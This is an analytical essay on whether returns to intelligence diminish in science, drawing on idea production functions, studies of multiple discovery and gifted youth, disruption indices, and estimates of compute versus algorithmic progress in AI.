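Smith had suggested something like Chollet's ceiling a year earlier. He said that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when talking about mathematics but only fairly smart when talking about where to have lunch. Perhaps hardly anyone could choose a lunch much better than a thoughtful person already does. If so, returns to intelligence stop early for choosing lunch but continue much further for mathematics, and Chollet's single ball would describe both poorly.

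Smith also points out that daily life and productivity growth have changed little, even though machines now outperform people at many mental tasks. This could be because achievement grows slowly with ability, or because governance and other frictions are holding back the use of AI, an explanation Smith quotes from the writer Ruxandra Teslo. Studies of gifted scientists test the link between ability and achievement more directly, though only within the human range.

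### Why brains stopped growing

An argument from evolution supports Chollet. Humans dominate other animals largely because of their intelligence, so natural selection should have kept increasing it for as long as the increase helped them survive and reproduce. Since people aren't all geniuses, the argument goes, more intelligence must have stopped helping at about the level people have now.

But natural selection favors a larger brain only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the drawbacks were large. The brain makes up about 2 percent of a person's weight and uses about 20 percent of the energy the body needs at rest. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Suppose the extra intelligence from a slightly larger brain would have raised the number of surviving children by 1 percent, while the need for more food and the more dangerous births would have lowered it by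 2 percent. Selection would then have kept brains small even though the extra intelligence was useful.

Machines don't face the limits that energy supply and childbirth place on the size of human brains. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, not people who made discoveries. An early human who invented a better trap bore the whole biological burden of a larger brain, while the neighbours could copy the trap. The returns to intelligence in trapping animals are also a poor guide to the returns in theoretical physics, which did not help anyone survive until very recently.

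A commenter on Astral Codex Ten draws the opposite conclusion from human evolution. The commenter argues that a few million years is too short a time for evolution to produce an entirely new kind of thinking, so it must mostly have scaled up an ape's brain. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If tripling a brain was enough to get from termite-fishing to general relativity, the gains in that range were enormous.

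Greater individual intelligence explains only part of the gap between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved. People had brains of modern size for more than 100,000 years before anyone wrote down an equation, so a large part of the gain came from language, larger populations and knowledge passed down through generations. The comparison with chimpanzees still counts against the idea that returns to intelligence had flattened before human intelligence evolved, but it doesn't show whether they flatten above the human level.

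### The rising cost of ideas

Economists have studied the cost of ideas with a formula they call the idea production function. A common version, based on work by the American economist Charles Jones in 1995, is

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the level of knowledge, measured by what it makes possible, such as the number of transistors on a chip.
- S is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
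- α (alpha) is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) describes how well efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If it is less than 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly further growth gets harder as knowledge accumulates. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep up the same growth rate forever.

Suppose λ = 1 and β = 3. When A doubles, A^(−3) falls to an eighth of its value, so keeping the same growth rate takes eight times the research effort. After a second doubling it takes 64 times the original effort, and after a third, 512 times. If A grows by 2 percent a year, it doubles about every 35 years, and research effort has to grow by about 6 percent a year.

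If effort stays constant instead, progress slows but never stops. If growth starts at 2 percent a year, the first doubling takes about 117 years and the second takes about another 930.

Suppose instead that AI multiplies research effort by a thousand overnight and that experiments don't limit progress. With the same values, A would grow about 8.4-fold in ten years, which would have taken just over a century at 2 percent a year. By the end of that decade, growth would have fallen to about 3.3 percent a year, even with a thousand times the original effort. Sharply diminishing returns are therefore compatible with a forecast like Amodei's, of 50 to 100 years of progress in a decade, though progress would be much slower in the decade after that.

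### Chips, crops and the whole economy

The best-known estimates come from a 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some useful quantity by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers.

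Bloom and colleagues' leading example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 percent a year. They added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and found that research effort had risen 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate had stayed steady, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or by 6.8 percent a year. When they counted only the research most closely tied to chips, the fall was eightfold.

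"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress across the whole American economy by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and machinery can't explain. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. According to Nintil, a follow-up in 2020 found the same pattern outside the United States.

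Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1 and estimated β as 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy. The figure for chips is surprisingly low for a famous example of ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of density raised the effort needed for the next by only about 15 percent, but there were so many doublings that effort rose 18-fold. For the economy, a doubling of productivity raises the effort needed more than tenfold. The returns to research thus differ hugely between fields, so an average across the economy is a poor guide to any one of them.

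### Challenges to the estimates

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to Bloom and colleagues' choice to define an idea as a proportional improvement. After about 25 doublings, a chip had some 32 million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as many as the first did. It seems odd to call that next doubling harder because it takes 18 times as many researchers. Bloom and colleagues conceded that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

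*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts patents instead of inferring the number of ideas from growth. It follows the patents of all US firms over 45 years and finds that the average number of patents per unit of research rose. Firms with more patents still grew faster, but the growth that patents didn't account for declined. The magazine Asterisk, reporting on an earlier version, put the rise in patents per unit of research at 50 percent since 1977, though the data vary so much that there may have been no change.

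Many of the new patents could be trivial. To check this, Fort and colleagues looked at breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Patents for the telephone and the typewriter score highly. Asterisk reports that firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, and suggests that the problem is that markets no longer reward the most productive firms. But changes in the law or in business strategy can raise the number of patents without any change in the number of ideas.

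Another possible explanation is that the average ability of researchers has fallen. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that the people best suited to research entered it first, so the profession's growth lowered the average substantially. On their account, a large part of the decline in research productivity is temporary and would end when the profession stopped growing. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so adding more would not lower their average ability. Estimates that attribute the effect of weaker researchers to harder problems would therefore make AI research look less promising than it is.

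Another, more basic source of uncertainty in the numbers is that researchers often can't find any measure of effort that predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn of this in *Estimating Idea Production*, where they tried several statistical methods on the economy, computer chess and other software. Effort surely does have an effect, so the available data are probably too poor to reveal it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that the rival explanations of falling research productivity have also drawn criticism.

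Even if ideas get harder to find, people may get better at finding them. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that growth depends on the balance between the two, and that growth has generally accelerated over the long run. *Scientific stagnation*, an essay on the site of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, discusses the less hopeful possibility that harder problems will cancel out the gains from growing computing power.

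In the formula, steadily growing effort leads to a constant growth rate, but that rate could be very high. If research effort doubled every year and β were 3, A would eventually grow by about 26 percent a year instead of 2 percent. Whether AI could supply such effort by improving itself depends partly on the ratio of λ to β in AI research.

### Whether revolutions reset the difficulty

The formula describes smooth progress, in which each discovery makes the next one harder. A revolution might reduce the difficulty by opening a field where the easy discoveries have not yet been made. Something like this happened in physics after 1925. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, recalled that a second-rate physicist could easily do first-rate work then.

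Bloom and colleagues considered a version of this objection: returns might diminish within steam power, then electricity, then semiconductors, while people keep growth going by inventing new fields. They replied that research productivity across the economy should then have stayed constant, but it had fallen 41-fold. This is a good reply about technology, since the total includes the gains from every new industry since the 1930s. If new industries did make progress easier again, they didn't do so often enough to stop the decline.

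The view that extra intelligence brings shrinking gains is a much weaker reply when the question is about concepts. Copernicus added nothing to the economic output of 1543, and general relativity had hardly any commercial use until satellite navigation, where engineers need it to correct the satellites' clocks. Judged by output, both revolutions would have looked like years of effort with no result.

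Medical research suggests that ideas don't always get harder to find. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues divided the years of life saved by the number of publications. This ratio rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell, so ideas apparently got easier to find before they got harder.

Chess software provides a clearer example of a jump. Erdil and colleagues tracked Stockfish, a free chess program, from 2013 to 2024 and measured how much less computation it needed to play equally well. Its efficiency mostly improved in small steps, but it jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced a neural network to judge positions. The technique came from programs for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, so counting only the work done on Stockfish would leave out much of the effort behind it. Erdil and colleagues discuss models that combine steady progress with sudden jumps. These models can describe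 how often jumps have occurred, but they don't explain what produces one. The new network was also only a new method within a game whose rules stayed the same.

Other researchers have tried to measure breaks with the past directly. The CD index rates a patent as disruptive if later patents cite it without also citing the older work it built on. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this research, Funk and Owen-Smith applied the index to 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005 and found that the average patent had become less disruptive. But the average also falls when the number of ordinary patents grows, even if just as many revolutionary ones appear each year. Critics add that longer lists of references lower the index.

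A little evidence links computation with novelty. Bianchini and colleagues looked for papers that introduced a term which later papers then used. After adjusting for differences such as the researchers' institutions and earlier citations, they estimated that a paper had about a 5 percent chance of introducing such a term if it used neither AI nor supercomputers, and a 16 percent chance if it used both. They acknowledge that abler researchers may simply have adopted these tools first. The measure also counts the names of new algorithms, which fall far short of new frameworks.

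### What machines could gain under a ceiling

Smith accepts that Chollet may be right about individual intelligence, but argues that machines could still bring huge gains in other ways. The simplest is copying, since a company can add machine minds by building data centres, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. Copying raises S in the idea production function, even if each mind's ability has a ceiling. But it doesn't lower β, so further ideas would still take more and more research effort, and copies that make the same mistakes would reduce λ.

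Smith's next example is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says that nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small tricks spread among the employees. He suggests that AI could work out such tricks for other factories by recording every movement with cameras and sensors and then proposing small experiments. This would depend more on handling huge amounts of data quickly than on great intelligence. It would also count as normal science or engineering, however valuable it was.

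Smith's boldest suggestion is that some phenomena may follow what he calls cloud laws, regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain but orderly enough for a machine to use. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of human communication with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently, though no one can state how they do it. Smith thinks economies or turbulent air might also follow cloud laws. If they do, groups of people with ordinary tools could not match the machines, because people have to simplify a pattern before they can share it.

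A reader of Noahpinion objected that engineers already control many systems without using the underlying laws, with simple devices that respond quickly to deviations. The reader added that AI has so far brought only marginal benefits in cases such as fusion reactors. Smith has compared the use of cloud laws to a new scientific revolution. Using them would change how people do science, but a machine that could steer turbulent air by a pattern nobody understands would leave the concepts of fluid physics unchanged unless someone drew a new idea from it.

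## Talent and timing in the history of science

If science is short of brainpower, exceptional people should matter greatly, and losing one of them should delay a discovery by decades. If a discovery has to wait until its field is ready, several people should make it at about the same time. Historians and psychologists have found both patterns, in different kinds of discovery. Where brainpower is the limit, the best use of compute would be to build a more intelligent machine. Where readiness is the limit, many copies of an ordinary machine might be enough, though they would achieve little before the field was ready.

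### Discoveries made more than once

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases in which people had independently made the same discovery or invention. It included calculus (Newton and Leibniz), sunspots (four observers in 1611) and natural selection (Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace). At least six men claimed to have invented the electric railway, and Kelly (2010) quotes Ogburn and Thomas asking whether the invention wasn't inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

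In 1961, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that more than one person would make them, and that only discoveries made once need explaining. One explanation is that news of a discovery stops everyone else from looking. Merton also observed that scientists worry a great deal about being first, which suggests that they expect rivals close behind. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments. Henry Cavendish left much of his work unpublished, so news of it could not stop others from looking, and other scientists later made many of the same discoveries.

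INSEAD Knowledge reports that critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 list for being vague about when two ideas count as the same. The list credits five men with the conservation of energy, for example, but Kuhn argued that the supposed co-discoverers had not all said the same thing. Agreement also doesn't make an idea true. The list includes the theory that the skull consists of modified vertebrae, which Johann Wolfgang von Goethe and Lorenz Oken both proposed and biologists later abandoned.

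Lists of multiples also leave out the discoveries nobody made. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, conceded that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed. That same year, the historian Derek de Solla Price modeled discovery as 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. About 368 apples get one hand, 264 get two or more, and 368 get none. Multiple discovery can therefore be common even though more than a third of the available discoveries go unmade. Price's model predicts three doubles for every triple, and Merton had counted 179 doubles and 51 triples, a ratio of 3.5.

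If ten times as many people worked in science, they would miss hardly any of the discoveries within reach. Running more copies of an AI could have the same effect, provided the copies don't all pursue the same discoveries.

Other researchers have measured how often duplication happens. The first three rows below come from Clancy's review *How common is independent discovery?* and the last two from Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). Potter took about 190 major inventions from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for independent attempts at each.

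| Sample | What counts as duplication | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academic scientists surveyed in 1966 | Someone else publishes first | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | More than one team works it out | 2.9% |
| US patents, about 1996–2012 | A formal dispute over who was first | 0.02% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | More than one serious attempt or workable description | 55% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | More than one success or near-success | 38% |

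Definitions explain part of the gap. Potter counts Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a transistor, although nobody could have built the device with the materials of the time. Historians also search much harder for forerunners of the light bulb than for those of an average patent.

But important problems do attract more people. In the protein data that Clancy reviews, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on structures that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

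The rates also suggest roughly how long the world would wait if a discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2.5 percent a year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 60 percent. At 10 percent a year, that falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. The mathematician Persi Diaconis, for example, was stuck on one problem for 20 years until the Cold War ended and he could ask a colleague from the Soviet Union, where mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

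Potter suspects that the risk is small, because duplication was common on his list even though it includes inventions whose value people recognised only later. He calls this weak evidence, since he did not separate these from the rest. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, adds that true one-offs often come from an accident or a failed experiment. The evidence strongly favours timing over talent for inventions that meet an obvious need, but there is much less evidence about ideas that hardly anyone was looking for.

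### Special and general relativity

The 1922 list includes at least two new frameworks, natural selection and non-Euclidean geometry, even though minor discoveries ought to be easier to duplicate because more people are capable of them. Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai developed non-Euclidean geometry independently, and Carl Friedrich Gauss probably reached it as well. Einstein's two theories of relativity suggest that duplication depends on how many people are already working on the problem.

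Others came close to special relativity before Einstein. By 1904 Lorentz had published equations relating the times and distances that observers in relative motion measure. In June 1905, a few weeks before Einstein submitted his paper, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré corrected those equations and showed that they apply to all forces. Both men kept the ether, which Einstein dropped, so their theories were not quite the same as his. But many physicists were working on the problem, because experiments kept failing to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Einstein later wrote that special relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905.

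Few people were looking for a new theory of gravity. Max Planck reportedly advised Einstein against the project because Planck thought he wouldn't succeed, and that nobody would believe him if he did. Nordström produced a rival theory, but it was wrong. Hilbert arrived at nearly the same equations in November 1915, but only after Einstein had spent a week in Göttingen that summer explaining the problem. Einstein's collaborator Leopold Infeld recalled that Einstein doubted anyone else would have found general relativity by the late 1930s.

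Without Einstein, particle physicists might still have found general relativity some decades later. From the 1950s, several physicists derived Einstein's equations by starting with flat space and a particle that carries the force of gravity, then requiring the theory to be consistent. However, they already knew the answer, so this route looks easier than it would have been for someone who didn't.

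General relativity is probably the best case for the importance of exceptional talent, and it suggests that such talent can produce a theory decades sooner. Comparing it with special relativity can't show how often frameworks depend on a single person, because the comparison covers only two theories, both by Einstein. It does fit Clancy's conclusion, because physicists could see in 1905 that the ether was a problem, while few thought the same of gravity in 1907.

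### What exceptional ability adds

Merton thought that genius and multiple discovery were compatible. He argued that other scientists would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take many people to do so. His example in 1961 was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who had shared at least 32 discoveries with a total of 30 other people, several of them outstanding scientists such as Hermann von Helmholtz. If numbers can replace talent at this rate, a company could make up for a mediocre model by running more copies. But Kelvin's shared discoveries are the ones that other people managed to make, so they aren't evidence of what it would take to replace him on the rest.

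In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley of Johns Hopkins University founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which measured ability directly by giving children of 12 or 13 the SAT, a test for university applicants of about 17. An ordinary school test would have been too easy to separate the best from the very best. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) followed 1,975 participants for 20 years, all of whom had scored in the top 1 percent for their age. Even within this group, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have earned doctorates, patents and posts at leading universities.

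Education might explain that result, since a high score helps a child get into a good university. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) therefore compared people with the same level of degree. The study tracked 1,586 participants for more than 25 years. At each degree level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), the share with at least one patent or scientific publication still rose with the early SAT score.

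A similar programme at Duke University identified 259 children who scored at about the one-in-10,000 level. By age 40, 37 percent had doctorates and 9 percent held patents, compared with about 1 percent of American adults. If ability follows a bell curve, the threshold for the top 1 in 10,000 is about 21 IQ points above the threshold for the top 1 percent. There is no sign that extra ability stops helping, at least over that range.

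These studies can't show how much of the high scorers' advantage came from ability itself. Those children may also have had richer parents, better schools or more encouragement, and the programmes that identified them offered them fast-paced courses. Comparing people with equal degrees removes only some of these differences. The studies also count patents and publications, which are usually new results, the lowest of the three grades of discovery, so they measure productivity much better than conceptual originality.

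An older study seems to suggest the opposite. In 1921 the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began following 1,528 Californian children, most of whom had IQs of at least 135. None won a Nobel Prize, but William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom his team had tested and turned down, each won the prize for physics.

The absence of Nobel laureates among the children Terman studied proves very little, because the prizes are so rare. Suppose one person in a million wins a science prize and these children were a hundred times as likely to win one. The expected number of winners in the group would be about 0.15, with an 86 percent chance of none. But the cases of Shockley and Alvarez show that a single childhood test can miss outstanding scientists, either because it measures ability poorly or because other qualities matter too.

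Intelligence can seem only weakly related to success among working scientists even if it matters a great deal. This apparent weakness leads many people to believe that intelligence stops mattering above some threshold. Suppose a graduate school admits anyone whose combined score for ability and persistence is high enough. The less able students who get in must be unusually persistent, which partly hides the effect of ability. Statisticians call the general problem range restriction, where a narrow or selected sample makes a relationship look weaker than it is. The Johns Hopkins study also covered a narrow range but still found an effect.

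This is therefore fairly strong evidence that greater ability keeps helping scientists throughout the human range, at least in producing results. Every participant was human, so the evidence can't show what happens beyond that range. A machine far more capable than the best human scientist might gain as much again, or it might be held back by one of the limits on evidence that no participant was clever enough to reach.

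### Whether disruptive work is declining

There are far more scientists today than in 1950, so if numbers were enough, breaks with the past should be more frequent. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) reported the opposite trend in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*. They applied the CD index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. For each one, they looked at the works of the following five years and counted

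- i, the number that cite it but none of its references
- j, the number that cite both it and at least one of its references
- k, the number that cite its references but not the work itself

The index is then

CD = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

It ranges from −1 for the least disruptive works to 1 for the most disruptive. A paper with i = 6, j = 2 and k = 12 scores 4/20, or 0.2.

The average disruptiveness score of papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field between 1945 and 2010, and the average for patents fell by roughly 80 to 90 percent between 1980 and 2010. However, the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the number of other works grew.

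Much of the dispute is about whether the index measures anything real. If k in the example rises from 12 to 32 only because reference lists have grown longer, the score falls from 0.2 to 0.1, even though nobody treats the paper any differently.

Missing data cause a bigger problem. If a database has no references for a paper, j and k are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Suppose 10 percent of old papers and 1 percent of recent ones lack references, and all other papers average 0.02. The average then falls from 0.118 to about 0.030, a drop of 75 percent with no change in the science. Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that papers with missing references account for the reported decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains after adjusting for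 these papers.

In *AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction*, Li, Lin and Wu (2024) used a simpler measure, the share of papers that score above zero. This share fell from 50 to 20 percent between 1965 and 2020 in a set of 41 million papers. The value of k can't affect this result because it never changes the sign of the score, but longer reference lists can still increase j. Over the same period, the share of papers that cite unusual combinations of journals rose from 35 to 55 percent. Li and colleagues blame the way science is organised. They argue that large teams that solve practical problems combine existing ideas, while individuals and small teams compete to replace them. They expect AI to speed up the decline unless scientists change their goals.

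They also reinterpret the index in a way that makes it less useful for studying revolutions. A paper with a high score usually replaces its best-known reference as an answer to the same question, whereas a conceptual revolution changes the questions. Even a real decline in the index would therefore be weak evidence about new frameworks. It would count mildly against the idea that adding researchers is enough, but it wouldn't show whether scientists lack good ideas or are being paid to do different work.

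### Discovery and acceptance

A new idea also needs other scientists to take it up. Merton pointed out that published discoveries have often gone unnoticed until someone made them again. He thought duplication was useful partly because several announcements are harder to miss than one.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) takes its title from Planck's remark that a new theory wins when its opponents die. The paper compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading figures were still alive. After one of these scientists died, their collaborators published much less in the subfield, while other scientists published about 8 percent more. Many of these other scientists came from outside the subfield. They drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely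 to become highly cited.

The newcomers were presumably just as able before the star died, and the death brought no new evidence, so something about the star's presence had kept them out. Since few of the stars could directly block publications or grants, outsiders may have doubted that they could compete, or expected the star's allies to resist them. Because the stars died at more or less arbitrary times, this is good evidence that their deaths caused the newcomers' entry. A field's social structure can clearly hold back work that people are ready to do, though an 8 percent rise in papers is far from a revolution.

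*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010), an earlier study of the deaths of 112 star scientists, found that the stars' co-authors published 5 to 8 percent less from then on, after adjusting for quality. Exceptional people therefore seem to raise the output of those around them while discouraging competitors.

*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues that whole sciences get stuck in inferior frameworks. Mabrok compares them to a training program that always steps downhill and so may settle in a valley that isn't the lowest. Referees judge a new formalism by the standards of the old one, and grant agencies want early results that only an established method can provide. His examples include the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who proposed in 1894 that wings get their lift from air circulating around them. Cambridge physicists dismissed the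 idea, partly because he was an outsider, and the British accepted it only after German researchers had made it work. But Mabrok offers no measurement to support his larger claim that scientists have missed better frameworks, and nobody can check it until someone finds one.

Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900, when three botanists reported the same patterns within a few months of one another. By then microscopists had described chromosomes and how cells divide, so biologists had a reason to care about units of inheritance. If a machine had written Mendel's paper in 1866, biologists would probably have ignored it for just as long, unless the machine could also have persuaded them to study cells under a microscope.

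## Computation and ideas in the progress of AI itself

Some ideas in AI may have had to wait for faster computers, as Mendel's laws had to wait for biologists who knew about chromosomes. The compute that developers use to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and few sciences have gained a resource so quickly. That makes AI the nearest thing to an experiment on whether compute brings new ideas, but it has no control group, because researchers kept changing their methods while the compute grew.

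### Sutton's four cases

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes the same pattern in four fields. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping. More general methods that could use far more computation then overtook these programs.

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Deep search, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
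| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game | Search combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech | Words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Hidden Markov models, then deep learning |
| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Convolutional networks |

A hidden Markov model infers a sequence of unseen states, such as speech sounds, from a noisy signal. A convolutional network passes the same small filters over every part of an image. People had to invent everything in the right-hand column, and the inventions mattered.

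Go shows how much ideas mattered. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. A chess player has about 35 legal moves each turn. With ideal pruning, which skips lines that can't affect the choice, looking 12 moves ahead takes about 35^6 positions, or 1.8 billion, which Deep Blue could examine in nine seconds. A Go player has about 250 legal moves, and examining 250^6 positions would have taken Deep Blue two weeks. If computers had doubled in speed every two years, they would have been about 700 times faster by 2016 and would still have needed almost half an hour for each move. Nobody knew how to write a good rule for judging Go positions either. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 using a different kind of search and networks that had learned to judge positions.

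Sutton does not deny any of this. He wants researchers to build in general methods for finding patterns, not the patterns they have already found. His lesson is therefore to look for ideas that keep improving as compute grows. It gives little support to the claim that one fixed method will do everything once it is large enough.

An older study also suggests that ideas contributed a large share of progress. In 2013 the researcher Katja Grace examined several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and other areas of computing. For the games, she estimated how much playing strength each doubling of hardware had added and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she found that better algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware did, though she thought her sample probably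 favoured fast-moving fields.

In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) raises a different doubt, about which problems Sutton's lesson applies to. Sutton's examples all come from fields with a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correct transcript, so they are weak evidence about problems for which nobody can yet recognise a good answer.

### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

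Researchers now measure the value of a new method by how much compute an old method would need to match it. If the old method needs 60 units of compute to reach a certain score and the new one needs 10, the new method is worth a sixfold increase in compute.

Single tests are awkward for this purpose because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They assumed that

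C = k · ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the training recipe, including the data.

To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta trained the models in each family at several sizes with the same recipe, so compute should explain the differences within a family. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, capability b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply compute F by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

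This answer is very sensitive to k. Using only the LLaMA 2 family gives a fourfold fall, using only LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall, and the full range is from no progress to a fiftyfold fall. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable ones, they got a fall of about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

Other estimates measure slightly different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers the initial training of models from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and the model's size fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a capability level that somebody has already reached, and includes post-training, the training that follows the initial learning from text. Tadepalli's *Efficiency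 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and relies mainly on the compute needed to run a model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published figures whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and ends with the researcher Anson Ho's best guess.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | not given |
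| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | not given |

These figures can't show whether compute or algorithms contributed more. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 1.6-fold algorithmic gain accounts for 23 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, a threefold gain for 41 percent, and a tenfold gain for 59 percent.

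"Algorithmic" is also a misleading name for some of the gains. Ho suspects that most of them come from better data, including text that other models wrote. His example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned to imitate a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's ability and took about 3 percent of the compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so part of what looks like a better method is compute used to train an earlier model.

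Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best language models. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and related each model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam to its compute, release date and developer. Improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute used for the best models grew almost 5,000-fold.

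The 5,000-fold figure overstates the trend. It compares Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, four months before Llama 2. At fivefold a year, compute would have grown only about 13-fold between the releases of Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, and a 7.5-fold gain from better methods is large by comparison. Methods also mattered much more for models trained with little compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on the exam fell 50-fold.

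Nearly all of the 809 models were transformers, too. Mertens and colleagues therefore compared developers who had already adopted the same basic design, and their results don't show what compute would have achieved without it.

### An idea that gains with scale

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation. The leading design until then was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from the 1990s. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, so it tends to lose details from far back. In a transformer, each word can draw directly on any earlier word through a calculation called attention. The transformer also processes all the words of a training text at once, which suits modern chips.

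In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds and compared how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. They measured prediction quality by the loss, minus the part that no model can remove. The last two rows of the table are extrapolations to larger compute budgets.

| Point of comparison | Extra compute the LSTM needs |
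|---|---|
| Loss of 3.4 | 7.9-fold |
| Loss of 2.5 | 29-fold |
| Typical budgets of 2017 | about 77-fold |
| Typical budgets of 2023, with an early transformer recipe | 352-fold |

Between the first two rows, the LSTM's disadvantage grew by a factor of 3.7. Based on the scaling exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, lowering the loss from 3.4 to 2.5 took about 27 times as much compute for a transformer and about 100 times as much for an LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grew from modest on a small computer to enormous at the scale of a large company.

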